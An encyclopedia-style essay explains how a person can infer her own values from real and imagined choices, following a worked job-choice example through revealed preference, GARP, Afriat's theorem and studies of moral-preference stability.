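# Inferring one's own values from real and imagined choices

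## What it means to infer values from choices

Inferring values from choices means working out how much a person cares about different things, such as money, family or the welfare of strangers, from what she has chosen and what she would choose. Economists developed the method to study shoppers, but a person can also apply it to herself. She may have good reason to, because hard decisions often depend on how much of one thing she would give up for more of another, and this is much harder to state than what she cares about, which is fairly easy to name. The subject belongs to economics and psychology as much as to ethics and the philosophy of self-knowledge.

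Suppose a woman named Mara keeps the accounts of a hospital in her hometown, twenty minutes from her parents. A firm in a city six hours away has offered her a job at nearly twice the pay. She doesn't know whether to go because she doesn't know how much she values money, family and helping others relative to one another.

She does have evidence. For six years she has given about 3% of her salary to a charity that distributes mosquito nets. She has turned down two better-paid jobs, one abroad and one with a property company in her own town. She has also imagined other choices, and thinks she would take the new job if the city were an hour away but refuse it at any salary if her father fell ill. Her own sense is that family comes first and money hardly matters, which doesn't quite fit with the two Christmases she spent at work for the overtime pay.

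### Choices, preferences and values

A choice is the act of taking one option when another was available. A preference is a state of mind in which a person ranks one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) adds that preferences are subjective and that they are comparative, unlike wants, which can concern a single thing. "Mara prefers the hospital to the firm" is a claim about Mara, not about which job is better.

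People have preferences about things they can't choose, and they sometimes choose against their preferences by mistake. Mara prefers that her parents stay healthy, though nobody will ever offer her that choice. The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, points out that someone may pick the worse of two options because she falsely believes the better one is unavailable. Suppose Mara turned down the job abroad because she assumed she would have to live there all year, when the employer would have let her work from home every other month. Her refusal is then evidence of how she values the job she imagined, but little evidence about the one on offer.

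Hausman argues that economists need a wider notion of preference than the everyday one, which is often just a taste that duty might override. If preferences together with beliefs are to determine what people choose, they must cover everything a person considers relevant to the choice, including moral commitments. They also don't have to follow self-interest. Hausman imagines Abigail, who prefers that one party win the Senate but correctly believes that the result won't affect her own interests. On this reading, Mara's donations express a preference in the full sense, and we don't need to look for a private benefit she gets from them.

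A value is something a person cares about across many situations, which helps explain her preferences and, in her own eyes, justify them. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* takes an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Someone who prefers her living room pink rather than grey is ranking two states of one room, while someone who prefers pink to grey is ranking two properties, which can turn up in any number of rooms, coats and cars. The same distinction applies to Mara. Her preference for the hospital over the property company was between two jobs in one spring. Her concern for doing useful work bears on those jobs, but also on the new offer, how she spends her weekends and offers nobody has made yet.

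The difference matters because Mara wants reasons. According to the same edition, "Because I preferred to" is a poor answer to why she turned a job down. Hausman similarly objects that if preferences concerned only the immediate objects of choice, the answer to every question about why someone chose something would be that she preferred it. A ranking of two old jobs alone also does not settle how a third compares with either. To apply her old choices to the new one, Mara has to know what about the options moved her.

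### Weights and utility functions

A weight is how much a value or attribute counts, relative to others, in a person's choices. A utility function assigns numbers to options so that preferred options get higher numbers. If Mara prefers the hospital to the firm, any function that gives the hospital the larger number represents her ranking, so 2 and 1 work as well as 900 and 1. Saying that Mara maximises utility means only that she chooses the option she ranks highest among those she thinks are available to her. The word "utility" misleads people here, and Hausman stresses that utility is not a special good that people pursue or accumulate.

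Even this modest representation requires her ranking to be complete, so that she can compare any two options, and transitive, so that if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she also ranks A at least as high as C. Real people's rankings are often incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of gap: those that observation or reflection could close in only one way, those that could close in several ways, and those that will not close at all. Mara's "I don't know" could reflect any of these. The inference is most straightforward if she has a ranking and hasn't found it yet.

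Weights require more than an ordering. The usual approach scores each option on each value separately, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up. Suppose Mara scores her two options from 0 to 10:

| Option | Money | Family | Helping others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm in the city | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Hospital at home | 4 | 8 | 5 |

With weights of 0.5 on money, 0.3 on family and 0.2 on helping, the firm gets 4.5 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 5.7 and the hospital gets 2.0 + 2.4 + 1.0 = 5.4, so Mara should go. If 0.1 of the weight moves from money to family, the totals become 5.0 and 5.8, so she should stay. With helping fixed at 0.2, the choice flips at a money weight of about 0.47, so Mara only needs to know whether her own weight on money is above or below that.

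The arithmetic makes some strong implicit assumptions. The size of the gap between 4 and 9 now matters, whereas before only their order did. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, showed how to recover such magnitudes from choices between gambles. If the best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst 0, then staying at the hospital has a utility of 0.7 if Mara is indifferent between staying for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst. Adding the scores also assumes that the value of one attribute doesn't depend on the level of another. For Mara it probably does, since a higher salary would pay for train tickets home. Finally, a weight is meaningful only relative to its scale. If she had scored money from 0 to 100, its weight would have to be a tenth as large to give the same answers, even though she cared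 about money just as much.

### Real and imagined choices

A real choice has consequences. When Mara refused the job abroad, somebody else got it. An imagined choice is one she makes in a described situation, where nothing follows from her answer. Both belong in the evidence, because a life contains too few real choices to determine a ranking. Ten possible jobs make forty-five pairs, and Mara has faced two or three of them. She also ranks some things she can never choose between, such as her parents' health and their illness, and asking her is the only way to learn those rankings.

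The answer can be treated as evidence in two ways. One is as behaviour, which other preferences, such as a wish for privacy or status, may have shaped. The other is as a report from someone with privileged access to her own mind, but then, as the older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, it is hard to explain how the answer could be false. When Mara asks herself questions at the kitchen table, she has no need to guard her privacy, but a wish to think well of herself may still shape her answers.

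### From shop counters to personal values

The idea of inferring preferences from choices grew out of economists' long move away from psychology. In *The Road to Rationalization*, the economist D. Wade Hands traces this move from the 1870s, when William Stanley Jevons, Léon Walras and Carl Menger based theories of demand on utility, which they understood as feelings of pleasure and pain. Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure such feelings accurately and that economists should use only rankings, as many were doing by the 1930s.

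In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), Paul Samuelson argued that the economists who had stopped claiming to know by introspection how utility behaves were open to their own criticism. They still made assumptions about the rate at which a consumer would trade one good for another, and introspection is no better a guide to that. He proposed to "start anew" and define preference by what people choose.

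A shopper with €60 buys two books at €20 each and two cinema tickets at €10 each. She could instead have bought three books, six tickets, or one book and four tickets. An observer who knows the prices can list everything she could have afforded and conclude, without asking her, that she ranks her basket at least as high as each alternative. This is a revealed preference, meaning a preference that an observer attributes to someone because she chose one option when another was available. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, Samuelson wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a price change had left her better off. If the shopper can still afford her old basket after the change but buys a different one, she is at least as well off as before, provided her tastes are the same.

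This reasoning applies to any alternatives a person might face, not only to goods in a shop. A salary can be divided among rent, train tickets and donations just as it can between books and cinema tickets. Researchers have since applied the same idea to gifts of money and to moral dilemmas, where the options differ in what happens to other people. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out a problem with this extension in 1977. People choose partly from commitment to a tradition or a moral principle, and when the data include such choices, a choice is no longer good evidence that the chooser is better off for it. This is a problem for Samuelson's original purpose but a much smaller one for Mara's, since she is asking what she values, and acting on some of her values may leave her worse off.

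Economists still disagree about what the method finds. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer hold that standard economics does not deal with mental processes at all, and Ken Binmore holds that preferences merely describe the pattern in choices and do not cause them. If preferences were only that pattern, Mara would have nothing to infer beyond her list of past choices. Hausman rejects this view, partly because a player in game theory has to rank outcomes that only her opponent can choose between, so her ranking cannot consist in her own choices. The philosopher Don Ross defends a middle position, that preferences are real in so far as attributing them helps explain and predict what someone does. The dispute hardly matters for forecasting next year's coffee sales, but Mara needs at least the middle position, because she is looking for something that explains her old choices and also applies to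 a job unlike any she has considered before.

### Learning one's own preferences and learning another's

An economist studying Mara would have her bank statements and perhaps her answers to a questionnaire. He would have to guess what she believed when she turned down the job abroad and which other options she had considered, while Mara can often remember. She can also imagine new choices whenever she likes and ask herself what she would do. And she has a sense of what matters to her, which may come from introspection (a route into her own mind that outsiders lack) or from self-perception (drawing conclusions from her own behaviour, as an outsider would).

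Her position also has drawbacks. Unlike the economist, she has a stake in the result, and would probably rather learn that she is devoted to her parents than to her salary. Her purpose is different too. The economist can treat a refusal that fits no pattern as noise and still predict her choices fairly well, but she has to decide whether it was a mistake and whether she would refuse again.

### The steps of the inference

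Put in order, the work that Mara has in front of her looks like this:

1. She gathers her choices, real and imagined, and notes for each what else she could have chosen, what she believed and what the circumstances were. Hausman's example is ice cream: whether Jack prefers two scoops to one depends on the dinner he has just eaten, on his diet and on whether the cone will drip on his suit. A job abroad is likewise a different option in a year when her father is waiting for an operation.

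2. She tests whether the choices are consistent. For purchases within a budget there is an exact condition, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, which a set of choices must meet to fit one utility function.

3. She estimates the weights, by looking for those under which the options she took come out ahead of the ones she refused. Say the property company scored 6 on money, 8 on family and 1 on helping, against the hospital's 4, 8 and 5. Taken at face value, her refusal implies that four points of helping were worth at least two points of money to her, so helping has at least half the weight of money. The first set of weights above fails that test and the second passes. The refusal has no bearing on the weight of family, because both jobs were equally close to her parents, and some weights that favour the firm still pass. She needs more choices.

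4. She compares the estimate with her self-report. She believes that money hardly counts, and the weights that best fit her choices may give it 0.4.

5. She settles the conflicts. She might correct her picture of herself, or disown some past choices as mistakes (the two Christmases, perhaps), or do some of each.

Her values are hard to infer because her choices are few and may be inconsistent with one another, and because her report of what she values may be unreliable.

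## Testing whether choices fit one set of preferences

Before Mara estimates any weights, she should check whether a single ranking could explain all her choices. If her choices contradict one another, no set of weights will rank each option she took above the alternatives she refused. When the choices are about how to divide a budget, she can test for contradictions with the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

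Suppose Mara has 12 tokens to divide between herself and the mosquito-net charity. On Monday, each euro for herself costs one token and each euro for the charity costs two. She spends all 12 tokens on €2 for herself and €5 for the charity, or (2, 5). On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and she spends all 12 tokens on (5, 2). On each day, the other day's bundle would have cost only 5 + 4 = 9 tokens. On Monday, for instance, she could have had (5, 2) and another €3 for herself, but she took (2, 5). If she prefers more money to less, both for herself and for the charity, no single ranking of the bundles fits both choices.

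### Direct and indirect revealed preference

*Giving According to GARP* (Andreoni and Miller, 2002) defines a direct revealed preference for bundle A over bundle B as choosing A when the person could have afforded B. Samuelson's original condition, the weak axiom, is that if she directly reveals a preference for A over a different bundle B, she never directly reveals one for B over A. Mara's choices on the two days violate this axiom.

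She can also contradict herself without breaking the weak axiom. Say she has 14 tokens to divide among herself, her parents and the charity, and does so three times at different prices:

| Prices (self, parents, charity) | Bundle she buys | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | A = (3, 1, 3) | 14 | 12 | 16 |
| (3, 1, 2) | B = (3, 3, 1) | 16 | 14 | 12 |
| (2, 3, 1) | C = (1, 3, 3) | 12 | 16 | 14 |

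When she bought A, she could have afforded B but not C. When she bought B, she could have afforded C but not A. So she ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, which indirectly reveals a preference for A over C. Yet when she bought C, she could have bought A for only 12 tokens. No ranking fits all three choices, even though no two of them conflict.

GARP covers chains of any length. It requires that if a person reveals a preference for A over B, directly or indirectly, she never chooses B when A would have cost less than she spent. The word "less" allows for ties, so someone who is indifferent between two bundles that both cost exactly 12 tokens can buy one today and the other tomorrow without being inconsistent.

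### Afriat's theorem

Anyone who always buys the affordable bundle with the highest utility will satisfy GARP. If she chose bundle A when she could afford bundle B, A has at least as much utility as B. If B would have left her with tokens over, A has strictly more, since she could have bought B and a little extra. If a chain of these comparisons led from A back to A, with a strict step anywhere in it, A would have more utility than itself, which is impossible.

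In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse, which is less obvious. His theorem is that a finite set of budget choices satisfies GARP if and only if some well-behaved utility function fits all of them. "Well-behaved" means that the function is continuous and that more of anything always raises utility. Without the second requirement the theorem would be trivial, because a function that gave every bundle the same number would fit any choices. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024), a survey of such results, reports that similar no-cycle conditions fully characterise many other models of choice. An observer can therefore check a finite list of Mara's choices for cycles without first guessing the shape of her utility function.

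Suppose she had instead bought (8, 2) on Monday and (2, 8) on Tuesday. Each bundle costs 12 tokens at its own day's prices and 18 at the other's. She could not have afforded either bundle on the day she bought the other, so GARP holds. One utility function that fits her choices is the smaller of a bundle's costs at Monday's and Tuesday's prices. Under this function, (8, 2) has a utility of 12, the highest of any bundle she could afford on Monday, and the same is true of (2, 8) on Tuesday. Afriat's general proof works in much the same way, except that he first has to rescale and shift the costs.

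Other functions also fit Mara's choices. One adds the square root of her own euros to the square root of the charity's. It scores (8, 2) at 4.24 and an equal split of (4, 4) at 4, whereas the cost-based function scores the two bundles equally. Mara can't choose between these functions just from knowing that her choices pass GARP. Passing also doesn't guarantee that her utility is a weighted sum of separate scores, like the one she used to compare the two jobs.

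### Afriat's efficiency index

GARP is all or nothing, so a person who misjudges one purchase by a cent fails it just like one who picks at random. In 1972, Afriat proposed a measure of how closely choices fit GARP, which economists call the critical cost efficiency index. It counts a bundle as rejected only if the bundle would have cost at most *e* times what the person spent, where *e* is a number between 0 and 1. At *e* = 1, this is the ordinary test. As *e* falls, fewer bundles count as rejected and the contradictions disappear. The index is the largest *e* at which no contradictions remain.

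In Mara's case, each rejected bundle would have cost 9 of her 12 tokens. If *e* is above 9/12, or 0.75, she could still have bought either bundle with tokens left over, so her choices contradict each other. At exactly 0.75, each rejected bundle would use up the whole reduced budget. GARP allows it to tie with the bundle she chose, so the contradiction disappears and her index is 0.75. If she had chosen (8, 2) and (2, 8), her index would be 1.

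Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, explain that an index of 0.95 means some utility function ranks each chosen bundle above anything more than 5% cheaper. Mara's margin of 25% is large. There is no natural cut-off, though the economist Hal Varian suggested 0.95 and others have followed him.

Another measure is how much money a trader could make from the inconsistency. He could buy (2, 5) at Tuesday's prices for 9 tokens and sell it to Mara at Monday's for 12, then buy (5, 2) at Monday's prices for 9 and sell it to her at Tuesday's for 12. His profit would be 6 of the 24 tokens she spends. A third measure is the largest share of her choices that are consistent with one another, which here is one half. Chen and colleagues found that people's scores on such measures correlate strongly, so it doesn't matter much which one a researcher picks.

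None of them shows which choice was the mistake, since dropping either Monday's or Tuesday's would make Mara consistent. She may also have made no mistake if her preferences changed, since GARP assumes they stayed the same. That assumption is reasonable for two days, but her real choices span six years. She might also fail GARP because the other available options affected how she ranked two bundles, or because she chooses differently when given the same choice twice.

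### Consistency in giving money away

Andreoni and Miller tested 176 economics students with real money. Each student divided tokens between herself and another student whose identity she did not know. Most students did this on eight budgets, and the 34 in the final session did it on eleven. A token was worth between one and four points, often more to one of the two students than to the other, so a student gave up between a quarter of a point and four points for each point the other received. Each point was worth ten cents. At the end, the experimenters picked one decision at random and paid it out.

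Eighteen students broke at least one of the axioms. For fourteen of them, an arbitrarily small change in their choices would have removed the violations, and only three had an efficiency index below 0.95. The authors conclude that over 98% of their subjects made choices consistent with maximising a utility function.

The students had very different utility functions. Forty kept everything, 25 always gave both people equal payoffs, and 11 gave the tokens to whoever would get more points from them. This is good news for Mara, since it means that a consistent ranking can include concern for other people and can differ a lot from one person to the next.

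However, the conditions were favourable. The students had only two "goods" to consider, had a calculator, and made all their decisions in about an hour. Andreoni and Miller note that earlier experiments with ordinary consumer goods had found much less consistency. Reinhard Sippel, who used eight goods ranging from Coca-Cola to video games, found that 95% of his subjects violated GARP, and Aurelio Mattei, also with eight goods, found violations in 30–50%. These figures count violations of any size, so the fair comparison is with the 18 of 176 students, about 10%, who violated GARP at all.

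### Moral dilemmas with a middle option

Some moral values may not trade off against others the way money for oneself trades off against money for a stranger. Mara thinks she would refuse the new job at any salary if her father fell ill. If this is an absolute demand, it has no weight for her to estimate.

The psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory suggests that some moral judgements are like this. When people are asked whether to push a bystander in front of a runaway trolley to save five workers, they have an emotional alarm reaction against killing him, while slower reasoning that weighs one death against five favours pushing. In 2012 Fiery Cushman and Greene proposed that the alarm is non-negotiable, meaning that a person may flip between the two answers but nothing in between will ever seem right to her. They called the idea speculative and asked for a test. The usual trolley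 dilemmas can't provide one because they offer no option between pushing and not pushing.

In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) wrote a dilemma that allows compromises. A country is certain to win a war and can end it sooner by bombing the enemy's civilians. In one scenario, 6 million soldiers will die if it drops no bombs, almost no soldiers will die if it kills 4 million civilians, and in between, each civilian death saves one and a half soldiers. Subjects chose the outcome that felt morally right, and their choices were hypothetical. The number of soldiers saved per civilian killed plays the role of a price, and it ranged from 1.17 to 7 over 21 scenarios, 15 of which offered compromises.

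In all, 1,745 American adults went through the 21 scenarios twice. In one round both the soldiers and the civilians were unwilling participants in the war. In the other, either the civilians had supported it or the soldiers had volunteered. Compromises were common, with 71% of subjects choosing at least one. The authors then counted GARP violations, of which a subject could make up to 152 in a round, and compared the subjects with simulated ones. These are the results where both groups were unwilling:

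| | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Subjects who compromised | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Simulated: random answers | about 0% | 1% | 61 |
| Simulated: random draws from real answers | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Simulated: consistent, with one slip | 39% | 76% | 1 |
| Simulated: extreme answers, with accidental compromises | 39% | 62% | 3 |

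The pass rate for all subjects was 77% when the civilians had supported the war and 78% when the soldiers had volunteered. Among subjects who compromised, the rates were 64% and 58%, respectively.

The most instructive comparison used simulated subjects whose answer to each scenario was copied from a randomly chosen real subject. They saved more soldiers when doing so meant sacrificing fewer civilians, as real subjects did on average, but their answers didn't come from a single ranking. They failed almost as badly as subjects who answered at random. Since responding sensibly to the trade-off is not enough to pass, the real subjects who compromised must have had something more stable behind their answers.

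Greene objected in a letter, *The dual-process theory of moral judgment does not deny...* (2023), that his theory allows for compromises and for judgements that respond to incentives. He cited his 2014 work with Amitai Shenhav on how people integrate emotional and utilitarian assessments. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to Greene*, answered that he had missed their central point, that the compromises satisfied GARP. They added that the 2014 paper does not discuss compromises or describe a process for selecting the best one.

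The results seem to refute the non-negotiable version of the theory. They are weaker evidence against a version in which people add together their aversion to killing civilians and the benefit of saving soldiers. Someone who adds up two considerations and picks the highest total is maximising something, so her choices would satisfy GARP too. Cosmides and colleagues can fairly complain that Greene has not spelled out such a version, but their experiment doesn't rule it out. Greene, answering a different critic in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), wrote that the theory "gets much right, but needs revision."

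Guzmán and colleagues also claim that their subjects must have been using intuition, because a subject who compromised by deliberate reasoning would have to keep track of up to 435 comparisons between outcomes to avoid contradictions. This looks too strong. A subject who resolved to sacrifice half the civilians every time would pass GARP without remembering any of her earlier answers, because, apart from rounding, she would be maximising the product of civilians spared and soldiers saved. Not everybody can have followed this rule, since the share of soldiers saved rose when fewer civilians had to be sacrificed for each one. But Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which people whose choices fitted a utility function were often using rules of thumb that imitate one. A pass shows that some utility function fits Mara's choices, but she may have reached them in another way.

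Guzmán and colleagues fitted a utility function to the average answers in the experiment. On a scale from 0 to 1, the weight on civilian lives was 0.61 when neither group was willing, 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered, and 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war. Most subjects gave different answers in their two rounds but were consistent within each. The researchers infer that the mind constructs a temporary function for each situation and then discards it. If so, Mara may have no fixed weights to discover. But a person with one fixed view, that people who choose to fight have accepted some of the risk, would give the same answers. Willingness would then be another attribute of the options, like distance from her parents in Mara's choice between jobs. Either way, Mara will need her notes on the circumstances of each choice.

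### What a pass shows

People can pass because the test was too easy. In her real job choices, for example, Mara chose the hospital over both the job abroad and the property company. Two choices with the same winner can't form a cycle, so she would have passed whatever she cared about.

The two budgets of 12 tokens are not a much harder test. They cross at (4, 4), and Mara contradicts herself only if she buys less than €4 for herself on Monday and less than €4 for the charity on Tuesday. Someone who picked a random point on each budget line would do each of these a third of the time, so he would contradict himself only one time in nine.

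Economists call the chance of catching such a random chooser the power of the test. Using a method that Stephen Bronars proposed in 1987, Andreoni and Miller simulated 50,000 random choosers, and 78.1% of them failed on the eight budgets and 94.7% on the eleven. This calculation can overstate a test's power if real people never choose near the points where contradictions arise, so they also simulated subjects by drawing at random from the choices that students had made on each budget. The failure rates were then 76.4% and 85.7%, so an easy test doesn't explain the students' near-perfect record. Mara could raise the power of her test by imagining more choices, with prices that make the budgets cross near bundles she might really pick.

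Chen and colleagues show how much the benchmark can matter. The average efficiency index was almost the same in a gambling task (0.941) and in supermarket purchases (0.946). They then shuffled each person's spending shares among her budgets and checked how often the shuffled choices scored higher than the real ones. At the usual 5% level, 77% of people beat this benchmark in the gambling task, but only 23% did in the supermarket. Part of the reason may be that shuffling barely changes the choices of a shopper who spends a similar share on meat every month, whether or not she has thought about them.

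Preferences can also be consistent without being good. The 40 students who kept every token passed perfectly. In the war dilemma, a subject who sacrificed all the civilians in all 21 scenarios satisfied GARP, and so did one who sacrificed none, though they can hardly both be right. Even spiteful choices can be consistent. Andreoni and Miller gave 34 of their students extra decisions in which they could reduce the other person's payoff only by reducing their own. Eight did so at least once, and a utility function that includes a dislike of unequal payoffs could explain all the choices of four of them. People can also give consistent answers that all depend on the same arbitrary starting point. If Mara passes a demanding test, she has reason to think she has a ranking to find, but she still has to ask whether she approves of it.

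### Consistency in one domain and in another

Mara might test herself on a convenient task, such as dividing tokens, and conclude that she chooses consistently in general. Chen and colleagues tested whether consistency in such a task carries over to grocery shopping. They used 24 months of purchase records from 1,055 frequent customers of a supermarket chain in southern China to score the consistency of their spending on meat and vegetables. The same people then made 22 decisions about how to divide 100 tokens between two accounts, only one of which would pay out, each with an equal chance.

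Customers' consistency scores for gambles and groceries were uncorrelated on all four measures.

The type of decision explains only part of this. In a second experiment, another 302 customers did the gambling task, shared money with a stranger, and divided a fixed sum between ham and tomatoes. Scores correlated at 0.41 between gambling and sharing, 0.31 between gambling and food, and 0.25 between sharing and food, so they carried over somewhat between different kinds of choice made in the same setting. Correlations within the supermarket were lower, ranging from about zero to 0.17 between pairs of food categories and from 0.11 to 0.19 between periods.

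Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency may be several skills instead of one. Noise is another possible explanation. Shopping records also reflect seasons, discounts and the time of day, and random variation in a score lowers its correlation with anything else. Correlations within the supermarket data rose when the researchers made stronger assumptions about the shape of people's preferences, but the correlation between supermarket and experimental scores stayed near zero.

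The study compares how consistent people were in the two settings, but it doesn't show whether they gave things the same weight in both. The low correlations are already a problem for Mara. If she is very consistent when dividing tokens with a charity, she has little reason to assume she is equally consistent when choosing between her salary and her parents, so she would have to test those choices directly.

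## When the same question gets different answers

Suppose Mara asks herself on Sunday whether she would take the new job if the city were three hours away instead of six, and decides she would. On Thursday she asks again and decides she wouldn't. A consistency test such as GARP can detect contradictions like this one but can't explain them.

There are at least four possible explanations. She may have slipped on one of the two days because she was tired or in a hurry. She may have put the question differently, thinking on Sunday of "double the pay" and on Thursday of "three hours from my parents". She may have no settled preference about a distance of three hours, in which case she made up an answer each time. Or her values may have changed in between, perhaps after a phone call with her father. Two answers are too few to tell these apart, but a longer series might do it:

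| Explanation | What Mara would find if she kept asking |
|---|---|
| Momentary error | Nearly all her answers agree. The exceptions are scattered, and she takes them back when she notices them. |
| Sensitivity to wording or order | Her answers agree within each version of the question and differ between versions. |
| No settled preference | Her answers vary even when the wording stays the same. They show no trend and don't fit her answers to related questions. |
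| Change of values | Her early answers agree with one another, and so do her late ones. Related answers shift at about the same time. |

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) drew up a similar list for the people AI companies pay to rate chatbot answers. They distinguish raters who have no opinion from raters who construct one on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. As evidence that many people have no opinion, they cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions barely correlated with their own answers months earlier. Constructed answers are more informative, because someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, which random utility models are designed to measure.

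The reason answers differ matters because random slips tend to cancel out over many answers, while the effects of wording may not. When people rated how harmful various prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistent raters' scores were skewed in one direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters moved the average rating by 13 points on a 100-point scale.

### Choosing between kidney patients

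Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the first study, the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, their child dependents, their drinking and their criminal records. In the second, they differed in years of life, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, ability to work after the transplant, and obesity. Six of the questions appeared in every session, and twice per session in the second study. The researchers shuffled the features and swapped the patients' sides to make the repeats harder to recognise. They analysed the 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second who gave at least 300 answers.

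The researchers meant three of the six repeated questions to be easy, and participants gave their usual answer to these at least 99% of the time. On the questions that divided them, participants departed from their usual answer 10–14% of the time on average, though the abstract gives the range as 10–18%. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study gave the same answer every time to each of the six questions.

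Carelessness explains little of this inconsistency. On the controversial questions, people took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones, for example 13.7 seconds against 9.1. In the second study, people also had to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. The number of features to compare doesn't explain the inconsistency either, since the options in one of the easy questions differed on all five features, just as they did in the hard ones.

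The best predictor of a changed answer was how close the choice was. The researchers estimated each participant's weights and used them to score each patient, much as Mara scored her two jobs. Participants switched more often when the two scores were closer, with a correlation of 0.43 between the gap in scores and the stability of the answers. Mara's change of mind may therefore mean only that money and family balance for her at a distance of about three hours. Unfortunately, close choices would also tell her the most about her weights, because an easy question gets the same answer under a wide range of them.

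A participant who is indifferent between two patients can also pick one on Monday and the other on Tuesday without any change in how she decides. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients themselves would care which one she picked.

### How much the fitted weights move

The researchers next asked whether people's whole way of deciding had changed. They fitted a separate statistical model to each participant's answers in each session, then used it to predict that participant's choice for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person made the same prediction about 80% of the time, compared with about 74% for models of different people.

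The true gap between agreeing with oneself and agreeing with a stranger is probably larger than six points, for two reasons. First, 60 answers are not many to fit a model to. When Boerstler and colleagues simulated choosers who always followed one fixed rule, models fitted to different sessions still agreed only about 88% of the time. Estimation error could therefore account for more than half of the 20% disagreement, although the size of that error may depend on the rule being simulated. Second, the comparison between strangers used models fitted to all of each person's sessions, which should contain less estimation error.

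Mara has a few real job choices and perhaps a few dozen imagined ones, so if she estimates her weights in March and again in June and gets different numbers, she shouldn't conclude that her values have changed.

### Telling change from noise

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with many more people. The results come from the 404 of 1,410 participants who completed at least three of the five sessions, held about two days apart, without failing an attention check. The patients now had eight features: child dependents, years of life gained, drinking, violent crimes, obesity, ability to work, time on the waiting list, and the chance of rejecting the kidney. Each session contained 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session. In two of the six, one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other. In another two,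 two features favoured each patient and the rest were equal. In the last two, four features favoured each patient.

People departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the question, and more often when the features conflicted more. People who took more features into account also gave less stable answers.

The time between answers can help separate change from noise. If Mara's values are stable and her answers vary only because of noise, a model fitted to her answers on Sunday should predict her answers on Tuesday and the following Monday about equally well. If her values are drifting, it should do worse on Monday. Keswani and colleagues found that models of the same person agreed less when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation was only −0.12. Some drift seems to have occurred within about a week, but it was small compared with the noise.

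They then divided participants by whether their answers to the repeated questions were stable and whether their fitted models were:

| | Models stable | Models unstable |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers stable** | 147 people | 49 people |
| **Answers unstable** | 55 people | 153 people |

The researchers split participants at the median on both measures, so about half count as unstable on each, however stable people are in general. The groups still differed. The researchers used entropy to measure how many features a person relied on. If *p*ₖ is feature *k*'s share of the total importance, entropy is −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ, which is 0 when one feature has all the importance and about 2.08 when all eight are equally important.

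Among the 147 people with stable answers, entropy fell from session to session, which means they relied more and more on the features that mattered most to them. The 55 people with stable models but unstable answers kept using many features throughout. The 153 who were unstable on both measures used the most features, and the weight they gave each one changed the most. Models trained on some of a person's answers mispredicted the rest 16 percentage points more often in this group than in the group with stable answers. In three of four tests, the models' predictions also got worse as more questions went by, which suggests that some of these people were really changing.

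Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show why someone's preferences changed. People whose entropy fell may have been working out what they cared about, or getting tired and taking shortcuts. People who kept using many features may not have formed a preference yet, or may have thought that every patient deserved a fresh look. The measure of shifting importance doesn't help much, because it adds up the changes from one session to the next, so random error alone would make it grow. The researchers therefore recommend asking people for their reasons. Mara can easily do this for herself by writing down why she said yes on Sunday and checking on Thursday whether she still finds the reason convincing.

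### Two versions of one question

People look far less consistent when a question comes back in a different form. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) tested whether a language model could predict people's decisions from an interview, and had 46 adults answer 25 dilemmas for comparison. Ten of the dilemmas formed five mirrored pairs, each posing the same trade-off in two forms. Participants took the same stance on both questions in only 32.6% of the pairs, compared with about 29% expected from random answers.

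The question format probably explains much of the inconsistency. One pair matched a multiple-choice question about local and global giving with a rating on a five-point scale. The scale had no equivalent of "no donation", so anyone who chose that answer counted as inconsistent whatever rating she gave. Other pairs reworded or reversed a statement, and a respondent who rated a statement neutral but leaned slightly one way on its reverse also counted as inconsistent. Another pair changed the kind of reward, but a person can be patient about one kind and impatient about another without contradicting herself.

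Consistency was possible under this scoring, since a language model that knew nothing about the participants took matching stances on 0.60 of the pairs. But each participant answered each question only once, so Su and colleagues can't say how often people would have changed their answers to an identical question. The figure of 0.326 combines momentary error, sensitivity to wording, and differences between the questions that may have been good reasons to answer differently.

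### When choices and valuations disagree

Mara could compare two jobs by choosing between them, or by putting a value on each, such as the yearly bonus that would be worth as much to her as the job. The two methods should produce the same ranking, but in 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that they often don't.

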